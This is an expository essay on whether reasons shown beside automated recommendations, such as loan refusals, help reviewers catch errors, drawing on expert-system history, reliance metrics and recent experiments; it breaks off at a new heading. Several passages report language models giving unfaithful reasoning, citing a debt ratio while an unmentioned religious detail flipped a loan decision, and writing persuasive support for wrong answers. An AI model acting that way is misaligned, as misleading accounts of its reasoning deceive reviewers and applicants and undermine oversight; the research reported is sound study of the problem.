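# Do argument-style explanations of automated recommendations improve human decisions?

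## What argument-style explanations are and how decisions are judged

Lenders, insurers, auditors and public agencies use software that recommends a decision on each case, such as refusing a loan or investigating a claim. A person, the reviewer, then accepts or overrides the recommendation. Some systems also show the reviewer reasons. An argument-style explanation is one that gives premises and shows how they support the recommendation or count against it. Designers hope that reviewers who see the reasons will catch more of the system's mistakes. A test of whether they do needs to specify what the reasons contain and what counts as a better decision.

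In an invented case, a self-employed electrician asks a lender for 12,000 euros over four years. She earns 2,500 euros a month, already repays 900 a month on other debts, and would pay 300 a month on the new loan. She has not missed a payment in six years. The system recommends refusal, and the reviewer might see any of four explanations beside it.

| Kind of explanation | What the reviewer reads |
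|---|---|
| Rule trace | Existing repayments (900) plus new repayment (300) = 1,200 a month. 1,200 / 2,500 = 48% of income. Rule 12: if repayments exceed 40% of income, recommend refusal, unless there is a guarantor. Guarantor: none. |
| Justification | Borrowers who repay more than 40% of their income have little left when income falls. Among the lender's past customers, those above that line defaulted far more often. |
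| Feature attribution | Repayments as a share of income: +0.30 towards refusal. Irregular income: +0.10. Six years without a missed payment: −0.15. |
| Opposed arguments | For refusal: repayments would take 48% of an irregular income. Against refusal: a car loan that costs her 400 a month ends in two months, and the share then falls to 32%. |

A rule trace lists, in order, the rules the system applied to the case and the facts that triggered them. The format goes back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s. A justification gives the domain knowledge that makes a rule sound. A feature attribution lists the inputs that pushed the output up or down, with their weights. It suits statistical models, which have no rules to trace. But it is barely an argument, because the reviewer learns that irregular income counted against the electrician but not why it should. The opposed arguments give the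 reviewer a case for each decision. Some researchers build them from an argumentation framework, which is a graph of arguments linked by attack and support, with a fixed method for computing which arguments to accept.

### The parts of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument*, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into parts that fit the loan case well. The claim is the conclusion that the lender should refuse. The data are the facts supporting it, here repayments of 1,200 euros against an income of 2,500. The warrant is the general rule that justifies drawing the claim from those facts, here the 40% limit in rule 12. The backing is the support for the warrant, here the default record of past customers. A rebuttal is a condition under which the claim doesn't follow even though the facts are correct and the rule is generally sound, such as a guarantor having signed for the debt.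 A qualifier is a word like "presumably" that marks how firmly the claim follows.

Bench-Capon, Lowes and McEnery (1991), in *Argument-based explanation of logic programs*, mapped this scheme onto the rules of a computer program. Their example was a rule under which someone is old if he is a man, his age is on file, that age is over 70, and he is not Tibetan (the rule's author supposed Tibetans to be exceptionally long-lived). A plain trace of the program's reasoning is a proof, so it presents all four conditions as equally important. But most people who ask why John is old want an argument, meaning enough of the reasoning to convince them, and for that they need to hear only that he is 80. The paper therefore labels each condition by its role, so that the program can distinguish a fact that supports the conclusion from an exception that nobody has raised.

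In the loan example, a rule trace supplies the claim, the data and the warrant. It supplies a rebuttal only if somebody wrote the exception into the rule. The trace includes the guarantor because rule 12 covers guarantors, but it omits the car loan that ends in two months because no rule covers it. The trace also lacks backing, which Bench-Capon and colleagues left out of their own scheme because it has no obvious counterpart in such a program. The practical reason, according to Darlington (2008) in *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems*, is that builders record experts' rules of thumb, since those are easier to collect and are enough to reach conclusions, and a trace can show only what the builders put in.

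With the trace alone, a reviewer can redo the arithmetic and confirm that there is no guarantor. The backing adds the purpose of the limit, which is to leave the borrower a margin in bad months. A reviewer who knows this and notices the car loan can see that the electrician will have that margin by the summer, so the rule fits her case poorly.

### Reasons the system used and reasons composed afterwards

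The trace shows the rules the system actually applied, a strength that other explanations may lack. Bench-Capon and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that a trace reflects the program's reasoning faithfully. The justification can be true and useful, and the lender's staff may have had it in mind when they wrote rule 12, but the program never consulted it in reaching this refusal.

Some feature attributions come directly from the structure of the model, while others come from a separate method that probes the model afterward. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that these separate methods often produce conflicting signals about the same model and case. Written explanations from language models may also fail to reflect how the model reached its answer. In their experiment, participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from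 the language model GPT-5.1. The model gave a verdict and a short rationale, and its instructions limited which evidence the rationale could cite. The rationale may match whatever produced the verdict, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

Suppose a statistical model refused the electrician mainly because of her postcode, and a text generator then wrote a paragraph about the 48%. The reviewer checks the 48%, finds it correct and accepts the refusal without learning that the postcode mattered. A correct recommendation can also come with a faulty explanation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, warn that explanations which oversimplify or misdescribe a decision can lead people to accept too many recommendations or too few. An argument written after the decision may still be a good one, and the reviewer can test it against the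 file like any other, so long as nobody mistakes it for a record of what the system did.

### Accuracy in a two-option decision

Judging decisions requires a standard of correctness that does not depend on the system. This is hard in lending, because a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Experimenters therefore use estimates or outside judges. In the used-car experiment, three automotive experts set the correct answers without seeing the model's advice.

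Once there is a standard, a recommendation to approve or refuse is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it. Two of the four combinations are errors. Over-reliance is accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding one that is right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, build their account of decision quality on these four outcomes. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *r* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer accepts, and *o* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer overrides. Then

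accuracy = *a·r* + (1 − *a*)·*o*.

Suppose the system is right in 80% of cases, so *a* = 0.80. Without reasons, reviewers accept 85% of the right recommendations and override 40% of the wrong ones. With reasons, they accept 90% of the right ones and override 20% of the wrong ones. The results over 1,000 applications are as follows.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 680 | 720 |
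| Right recommendations overridden (under-reliance) | 120 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (over-reliance) | 120 | 160 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 760 | 760 |
| Recommendations accepted in total | 800 | 880 |

Accuracy is 0.76 both times, although acceptance has risen from 80% to 88%. When four in five recommendations are right, a gain of one percentage point in *r* offsets a loss of four in *o*, so a display that only makes people more compliant can hold accuracy steady or even raise it.

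The reviewers were worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones when they were given reasons. Without reasons, they accepted 85% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones, a gap of 25 points. With reasons, they accepted 90% and 80%, a gap of 10 points. Schoeffer and colleagues give a useful baseline, the accuracy expected from someone who accepts the same number of recommendations without knowing which are right. This baseline is 68% for the reviewers without reasons, who accepted 80% of all recommendations, and about 73% for those with reasons, who accepted 88%. The reviewers beat it by eight points without reasons and by about three with them.

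A lending experiment had results much like those in the invented example. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), 121 lay people each decided on 12 loan applications, with a recommendation that was right on eight and wrong on four. Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw the predicted financial outcome of lending and of not lending. Accuracy was nearly the same without the predicted outcomes (65.9%) as with them (65.5%), but participants who saw them accepted more of the wrong recommendations (70.9% versus 62.0%). The groups were small and the difference in acceptance was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so the result illustrates the mechanism but does not prove it.

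In the used-car experiment, participants' accuracy rose while they caught fewer of the system's errors. The system was right 75% of the time. Between the barest display and the richest, participants' acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, their overriding of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, and their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. An evaluation that reported only accuracy would have missed the fall in overriding. Mishra and colleagues found no statistically clear difference in overriding across their four displays, but they also found no sign that the richer ones helped people spot bad advice.

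Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although some cost a lender more than others. If a wrongful approval costs the lender 6,000 euros in unpaid debt and a wrongful refusal costs 2,000 in lost interest, then 240 errors split evenly between the two cost 960,000 euros. The same 240 errors cost 1.2 million if 180 of them are wrongful approvals. Neither total includes the applicant's own loss from a wrongful refusal. These costs do not correspond to over-reliance and under-reliance, because accepting a wrong recommendation can produce either a wrongful refusal or a wrongful approval. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest scores that penalise over-reliance more heavily than under-reliance, which helps in some settings, but a lender would still need to count approvals and refusals separately. In the lending experiment, the extra acceptance came largely from recommendations not to lend, where the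 display showed a predicted loss. If that pattern is real, such a display would shift mistakes towards wrongful refusals.

### What a test has to compare

A recommendation can change decisions even when no reasons are attached. An experiment that compares people who see a recommendation plus reasons with people who see nothing therefore can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the recommendation. Separating them requires randomly assigning some participants to see only the recommendation, on the same cases. In one of the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more accurate when they saw the system's prediction. When they then saw an explanation as well, they became more confident but no more accurate. If the experiment had not measured accuracy between these two steps, the explanation would have appeared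 to improve accuracy.

The groups being compared should also differ in only one thing. The richest display in the used-car experiment added both written explanations and the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone. Mishra and colleagues had four groups, so they could compare the effects of the two additions separately. Participants overrode wrong advice measurably less often when they saw the separate verdicts (35.8%, down from 41.9%), but not when they saw the explanations (40.0% against 37.7%).

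People who decide alone will sometimes make the same mistake as the system, and it would be odd to call that reliance. *From Text to Trust* (2025) includes a group that saw no recommendations, which shows how often unaided decisions happen to match the wrong recommendations. Another baseline is each participant's own answer before seeing the recommendation, which 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis collected. Schoeffer and colleagues object that people may cling to their first answer, and that many real reviewers never form one before the recommendation appears.

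People's decisions can also be compared with the system's recommendations alone. In the invented example, a lender that accepted every recommendation would reach 0.80, better than the reviewers did with or without reasons. The used-car participants also stayed below their system's 75% under every display. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a more demanding benchmark, the best result possible from combining the person's own prediction with the system's recommendation. Small tests can make all these comparisons misleading. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that when a system is right on seven of ten cases, someone who accepts seven of its recommendations at random will beat it about 18% of the time.

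### Trust, satisfaction and acceptance

Much of the older research on explanations did not measure whether decisions were correct. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) studied how explanations changed auditors' beliefs about a system's conclusions. *Explanations from intelligent systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) concluded that explanations built on Toulmin's model should be more persuasive and lead to greater trust, agreement, satisfaction and acceptance. All four can rise even when the recommendation is wrong. In the invented example, acceptance rose by eight points, but there were no additional correct decisions.

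Trust is an attitude towards a system, and it does not determine whether a person accepts a particular recommendation. A reviewer who is short of time may accept recommendations from a system he distrusts, and another may trust the system in general but override it on a case she knows well. Behavioural measures can be as uninformative as measures of trust. Raees and Papangelis point out that the rate at which people agree with a system, or switch to its answer, does not show whether the advice was right.

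In *Explaining reasoning*, a survey of explanation in expert systems, Southwick (1991) proposed a stricter test, judging an explanation by whether users can act on the conclusion or refute it. Some explanations leave users content with a conclusion without giving them the information they would need to refute it. For the electrician's reviewer, that information includes the date the car loan ends.

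## The view that stated reasons make a recommendation checkable

A reviewer who sees the reasons for a recommendation can check them, instead of having to trust the recommendation or start again. The builders of the first expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, reasoned this way. Their model was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed to diagnose infections and recommend drugs. It asked a doctor questions one at a time, and the doctor could interrupt to ask his own.

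*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a session with MYCIN. When the program's fifteenth question asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, then lists three facts already established about the organism and the rule it is trying to apply. Under that rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again brings up the higher-level rule that will use the category to identify the organism. Typing HOW traces an established fact back to its source. For one of the three facts, the program cites rule 27, and for another it prints "You said so" with the number of the question. To produce these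 answers, MYCIN kept a record of every goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried for each, and the clause at which any unsuccessful rule had failed.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's developers, says the explanation feature began as a tool for finding bugs. The developers credit a 1973 essay by Anthony Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, with the larger ambition of having a program identify the steps and facts behind a conclusion so that an expert could correct them. Lacave and Díez (2004) argue in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* that without explanations, users could not reject a wrong recommendation and would hesitate to accept a right one.

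Stated reasons aren't necessary for checking a recommendation, because a doctor who works out the diagnosis alone can reject a bad recommendation without seeing any reasons for it. Reasons might let the doctor do this with less effort, but the early evidence doesn't settle whether they do. In a survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a consultation program, but this only shows that doctors wanted them. MYCIN's developers also listed persuasion among the purposes of explanation, along with debugging and understanding.

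### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The reasons shown are the reasons the system used.
2. If the recommendation is wrong, the mistake is visible in those reasons.
3. The reviewer can recognise the mistake.
4. Checking the reasons costs the reviewer less than deciding the case afresh.

If all four hold, reviewers who see reasons should override more of the wrong recommendations and still accept the right ones. If any one doesn't hold, the argument fails. Even an expert won't find a mistake that the reasons don't contain, and may not read the reasons if that takes as long as deciding the case.

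The argument is strongest for rule traces, because they meet its first premise by construction. How much a trace reveals depends on the kind of error, and the recommendation on the electrician's loan can go wrong in at least three ways.

Stated reasons can expose a false fact. Suppose the lender's file still includes a debt of 250 euros a month that the electrician cleared last spring. Her existing repayments are then 650 euros, not 900. The new loan brings them to 950, or 38% of her income, so rule 12 should not have applied. The trace prints the 900 as a premise, so a reviewer who compares it with her bank statements will find the mistake and can redo the sum. MYCIN's "You said so" was useful in the same way, because it sent the doctor back to an answer he might have got wrong.

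**A rule that gives one fact too much weight.** Suppose instead that every figure is right, but the 40% limit is too strict for someone with her record. Under rule 12, the repayment share decides the case, and her six years without a missed payment have no effect. The trace shows that a single ratio settled the case, but it doesn't include the backing for the limit, and a reviewer may take 40% for company policy. MYCIN had the same gap. Its rules condensed a model of disease that they did not state, as William Clancey, one of its developers, pointed out in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. The developers attributed a large group of MYCIN's inadequate answers to this gap. For rule 12, the backing would need to include the default rate among borrowers above 40% who had never missed a payment.

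The trace leaves out a relevant fact, that the car loan ends in two months. A designer could not fix this by printing everything the system ignored. As Gilbert (1989) observes in *Explanation and dialogue*, there is no end to the reasons why a program did not reach some other conclusion, and nearly all of them would seem irrelevant to the user.

The trace still helps somewhat here. Because it is complete, a reviewer who happens to know about the car loan can confirm that the system did not use it. With only a recommendation, she would have to guess whether the refusal already accounted for the loan, and she might defer to the system because she assumed it did.

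A trace exposes false facts well, overweighted rules in part, and omissions only to someone who already has the missing fact in mind. In each case the reviewer needs something from outside the trace, whether the bank statements, a sense of which borrowers default, or the date of the last car payment. Gilbert thought this was why traces suited the engineers who built the systems better than the people who used them. A trace shows a rule with one case's values filled in. To judge the rule, a reader has to work out its general form, which is hard for anyone who doesn't already know the rules. Early traces were also long because they included routine arithmetic and repeated a deduction each time the program used it. The electrician's trace has one rule and two sums, but Lacave and Díez found that it is very difficult to get a coherent argument from a trace once a program chains many rules together.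 The UK Financial Conduct Authority has run an experiment on whether people notice a faulty rule when they see it.

### When checking is cheaper than deciding

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the premise about effort in five online experiments with 731 participants. They assume that over-reliance is a choice. People can work on a problem alone, verify the answer they have received, or save effort by simply accepting it. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes verifying easy enough to be worthwhile.

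Suppose a system is wrong in 20% of cases, and each mistake the reviewer misses gives her 30 minutes of later work. A check that always finds the mistake then saves her an average of six minutes per case, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. She will check a clear explanation if that takes three minutes, but she won't spend 25 minutes reassessing the application from scratch. If the explanation takes ten minutes to follow, she will accept whatever the system recommends, even if the explanation is accurate.

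In the experiments, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed unaided in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares a side. A second experiment replaced the drawn route with written directions such as "left, up, right", which contain the same information but take much more effort to follow.

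The table gives the estimated reduction in over-reliance when participants saw the drawn route. The numbers are on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points, and zero means no difference.

| Maze | Drawn route compared with | Reduction in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Suggestion only | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | Suggestion only | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
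| Large | Suggestion only | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Large, with bonuses for right answers | Suggestion only | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |
| Medium | Written directions | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Large | Written directions | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |

In small mazes, people can find the exit about as fast as they can check a route, and the drawn route made no difference. In large mazes, where spotting a crossed wall is much quicker than finding the exit, the drawn route clearly reduced over-reliance. An exploratory analysis found that accuracy in the large mazes also rose. People who received written directions accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who received no explanation.

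The other experiments fit the same account. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. When a right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay to see the route along with the suggestion. They gave up about 17 more credits (out of 100) in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions.

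This is good evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance, and that the effort of checking them affects whether they do. But the mazes were designed to satisfy the other premises. A wrong suggestion always came with an impossible step through a wall, which anyone can recognise. The trace of the electrician's refusal has no such step, since its flaw is an omission. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used "perfect" explanations, which real systems don't supply, and that the stakes were low. The failure of the written directions should also worry designers of argument-style explanations, most of which are text. The electrician's case is closer to field experiments in which loan evaluators saw an algorithm's reasons.

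### Whether the reasons shown are the reasons used

Rule traces record what the program did, but some explanations depart from that record. Lacave and Díez describe a line of work from around 1990, called reconstructive explanation, that treated reasoning and explaining as separate tasks. Its proponents argued that human experts don't recite every step they took, and that they sometimes add arguments that played no part in reaching the answer. A program could do the same. The result may well be easier to follow, but the first premise no longer holds, because the explanation can include arguments the program didn't use to reach its answer.

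Language models have made such explanations easy to produce. A lender might score applicants with a statistical model and have a language model write up the reasons. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested this arrangement on consumer loans from the US platform LendingClub. They trained two credit-risk models on 24 facts about each borrower. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For each borrower, they ranked the facts by how much each contributed to the score. They then gave the cases to the language models GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

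When the prompt included the ranking, the language models copied it with only one error in 3,000 outputs, writing "Past 2 Months" for "Past 2 Years" in the name of a fact about late payments. When the prompt gave only the borrower's details, the predicted risk and the outcome of the loan, the models had to work out which four facts mattered most. On average they named between 6% and 23% of the right ones, depending on the pairing of models. Picking four of the 24 facts at random would get 17% right on average. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the models' range to between 18% and 52%.

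For the logistic regression, the ranking is an exact breakdown of the score, so errors in the ranking can't explain the mismatch. The XGBoost ranking is less certain because it came from SHAP, a widely used method of computing feature attributions after the fact. GPT-4-turbo is an old model, but a newer one would face much the same problem, because one borrower's figures don't reveal the weights inside a separate credit model. Unaided, the language models probably relied on general ideas about what makes borrowers risky, as Geng and colleagues suggest. A paragraph based on those ideas would sound right to a loan officer, who shares them. The remedy is to compute the ranking first and have the language model only put it into words, although the copying test asked for ranked lists, so it doesn't show what happens when the model turns a list into prose.

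The language model may also make the recommendation itself and write out its reasoning as it does so, which is known as chain of thought. The reasons and the recommendation then at least come from the same system. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines such reasoning as faithful if it identifies all the factors that causally affected the decision and correctly describes how they combined to produce it. Logically sound reasoning can still be unfaithful, because the conclusion may have depended on something else.

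Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found failures of this kind in loan decisions. They gave seven language models, most of them from 2025, pairs of synthetic applications that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. They counted an attribute as an unstated influence if changing it moved approvals significantly in one direction and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Every model had at least one such influence. In one pair with identical finances, adding a sentence about religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Without mentioning religion in either case, the model justified the refusal by describing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and the approval by describing the same ratio as outweighed by good credit.

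A reviewer who checked the ratio would have found it correct both times. The unstated influences shifted approval rates by only 1.5 to 6 percentage points, so they changed nothing for most applicants. Some may also reflect side effects of how the researchers edited the applications. But even a careful reviewer can't detect such a shift from a single file, only by comparing many matched pairs.

Newer findings are similar. For *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations with language models, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In models that reason before answering, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. A lender could do the same. If the system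 really recommended refusing the electrician because of the 48%, then cutting her repayments until the share is 38% should change the recommendation, and changing her postcode should not. An investigation in the paper took 5 to 15 such edits and cost one or two dollars, so a lender's technical staff could afford to test a sample of cases, though no reviewer would do it for each file.

Unfaithful reasons also make omissions harder to interpret. If a complete trace doesn't include the car loan, a reader can conclude that the system did not use it. The reader can't conclude this from a composed paragraph, because the system may have used the loan without mentioning it, ignored it, or used something worse.

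### The legal demand for explanations

European law has adopted much of the argument for checkable reasons, but mostly for the applicant's benefit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions that significantly affect them. It also lets them demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. An explicit right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, and lawyers have long disagreed about its legal force. These provisions concern decisions that a machine makes alone. However, in its Schufa ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on the score, so a person's final approval does not necessarily remove the protection.

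In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court explained what applicants may ask for. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might meet this requirement, but giving her a complex formula would not. The words "actually applied" make the first premise a legal requirement, so a plausible paragraph written without reference to the scoring model would not satisfy it.

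The EU's AI Act also requires that people who oversee high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, be able to interpret the system's output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. People harmed by a decision may ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

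It makes sense to give the reasons to the applicant, because she is well placed to check the premises. The electrician knows which debts she has cleared and when her last car payment is due, and she has more to gain from an hour of checking than a reviewer with forty files. It is less clear whether current explanations are fit for this purpose. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed sample explanations of a refused loan to experts in data protection law, who answered as if they were a bank's internal legal adviser. Nine experts completed the questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The samples included SHAP charts, examples of changes that would have led to approval, and pairs of rules, one for refusal and one for approval.

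Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete, and a poor basis for contesting a refusal. One said of the chart describing the whole model that it did not seem possible to "build up a coherent argument solely on this explanation". Their answers were nearly the same for a correct refusal and a mistaken one. The study had too few participants to rank the formats, and it recorded opinions about explanations rather than success in finding errors. Still, the comments on the examples of changes fit what the loan case suggests. One expert thought the examples let customers check that the bank had entered their data correctly. Another found it hard to imagine how an individual could use any explanation to assess the risk of discrimination, and said that this one had not helped.

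## The view that stated reasons mainly persuade

A reviewer can also read the reasons for a recommendation without checking them. Critics of explanations think reviewers usually do this, and that a fluent reason makes people more confident in a conclusion whether or not it is right. In the electrician's file, the statement that repayments take 48% of an irregular income sounds like prudent lending, and it would still sound that way if the 48% included a debt she had already cleared.

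The critics need not deny that a good reason is evidence. If a system can offer convincing reasons more often when it is right than when it is wrong, a reviewer should become more confident on reading one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The reviewer multiplies the odds that the recommendation is right by

P(convincing reason | right) / P(convincing reason | wrong).

Take two invented systems, each right in 80% of cases, so that the odds before reading are 4 to 1.

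| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reason convinces when the recommendation is right | 90% | 90% |
| Reason convinces when the recommendation is wrong | 30% | 85% |
| Chance of being right, after a convincing reason | 92% | 81% |
| Chance of being right, after an unconvincing reason | 36% | 73% |

Reading system A's reasons helps the reviewer, because she should override the recommendation when they don't convince her. System B's recommendation is probably right whether or not its reasons convince her, so they should never change her decision. If reading them makes her much more confident in the recommendation, they have persuaded her more than the evidence they provide justifies.

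Language models can easily end up like system B. For an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was. It wrote a supporting paragraph every time.

### The explanation effect

Psychologists have long known that explaining why something would happen makes it seem more likely. They call this the explanation effect. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman describe an early demonstration in which people explained hypothetical later events in the lives of patients. In other experiments, people who explained why risk-takers make better firefighters believed in the connection more strongly than people who had not explained it.

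Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed such studies and proposed that people explain a claim by temporarily assuming it is true and seeing how well it accounts for the evidence. In his account, this changes how they frame the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what they look for next, and rival claims come to seem less likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had proposed more simply that an event seems more likely once it is easier to imagine. In one of his experiments, students imagined Jimmy Carter winning the coming presidential election. Under either account, explaining or imagining a claim can make it seem more likely even if it is false.

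In most of these experiments, people produced the explanation themselves, whereas a reviewer reads one written by somebody or something else. Tešić and Hahn (2023) studied the second situation in five experiments, reported in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*. Receiving an explanation raised people's confidence in the claim, partly because it made the explainer seem more reliable. In the last experiment, explanations from unreliable explainers made more difference than those from reliable ones.

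That result is worrying if a poor system can gain the most by explaining itself, but it also has a less worrying interpretation. People already believe a reliable source, so an explanation adds less, while a sound explanation from an unreliable source gives them something to judge apart from the source. Much depends on whether the reader can judge the explanation, and Tešić and Hahn repeatedly found that background knowledge mattered.

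In 1995, Swinney applied the explanation effect to users of an expert system. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, reports that 41 professional auditors read printouts about a hypothetical audit. The system had concluded that a reserve against loan losses was either adequate or inadequate. Swinney compared the influence of the system's explanations with that of explanations the auditors wrote themselves. The worry was that a well-explained favourable conclusion would make auditors less sceptical, and scepticism is a large part of an audit's purpose. The experiment measured agreement with the system, so it could show whether the auditors were persuaded but not whether they were right to be.

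### What moved auditors' beliefs

The same limit applies to the best-known early experiment, which Ye and Johnson reported in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. They simulated an expert system that analysed the accounts of a hypothetical medical products company, and wrote its conclusions and explanations themselves. Their participants were twenty practising auditors, all with more than six years' experience.

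Ye and Johnson based three kinds of explanation on Toulmin's model of argument. Besides traces and justifications, the auditors could read strategy explanations, which described the overall plan behind the system's steps. For the electrician's loan, that plan might be to check whether an applicant can afford the repayments before considering payment history.

After seeing all three kinds of explanation in a practice case, the auditors worked through six of the system's conclusions. For each, they rated how strongly they believed it, chose one kind of explanation to read, and rated their belief again. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to them, and justifications changed their beliefs the most. They preferred traces and justifications to strategy explanations and spent longer reading them.

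The design leaves some doubt about the size of these effects. Because the auditors chose what to read, those who asked for a justification may have been the most ready to change their minds. No group gave a second rating without reading anything, so part of the change could come from thinking again. Twenty people is also a small sample for comparing three kinds of explanation.

The study also cannot show that explanations improved decisions, because it measured acceptance and had no outside standard for whether a conclusion was correct. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in fields like auditing, where judgements have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Errors that people were persuaded to accept could also go unnoticed longest in those fields.

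The result complicates the case for checkable reasons, because the justification, which supplies the backing missing from a rule trace, was also the most persuasive explanation the auditors read. Good backing ought to persuade, but a designer can't infer from greater acceptance that reviewers used the backing to check anything. Later work on insolvency decisions has the same ambiguity. In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, Arnold, Herbert and colleagues (2006) found that experts followed the system more closely when it explained its recommendations afterwards.

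### Plain and persuasive explanations from a language model

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, did have correct answers to compare decisions with. They recruited 320 people online and gave each 20 cases from one of two datasets. Half judged whether an adult earned more than a certain income, and half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted the answer in every case. In tests, its predictions were correct for 72% to 76% of the incomes and 67% to 69% of the students.

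A quarter of the participants saw only a recommendation. The others also saw an explanation from GPT-4o, which the researchers had prompted to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants learned the right answer after each case. The table compares the four displays, with both datasets combined.

| Display | Following the prediction, compared with a bare recommendation | Participants more accurate than the system |
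|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | – | 24 of 80 (30.0%) |
| Neutral explanation | More often (p = 0.03) | 25 of 80 (31.2%) |
| Persuasive explanation | Perhaps more often (p < 0.09) | 18 of 80 (22.5%) |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | No clear difference | 19 of 80 (23.8%) |

Accuracy did not differ measurably across the displays (p = 0.44), but how often people followed the prediction did differ (p = 0.03). In an exploratory analysis, explanations led people to follow wrong predictions more often, and by at least as much as right ones, which may be why the extra reliance did not help. People were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw only the recommendation. The differences in how many people beat the system could easily be due to chance.

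Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive wording would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but neither prediction held. The plain explanation had the clearest effect on reliance, and the extreme one may have put readers off with its exaggerated language. Editing out salesmanship would therefore not fully solve the problem for designers, because even an ordinary, good-faith reason made people more compliant.

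The accuracy result is weaker evidence than it may look. Suppose explanations raised acceptance by five percentage points for right and wrong predictions alike, and the system was right 70% of the time. Accuracy would rise by two points, which an experiment with 80 people per display could easily miss. Marusich and colleagues can therefore rule out a large benefit but not a small one. They also compared GPT-4o's explanations with text that newer models wrote from the same prompts, and found no reason to expect substantially different results.

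### Sources and visible contradictions

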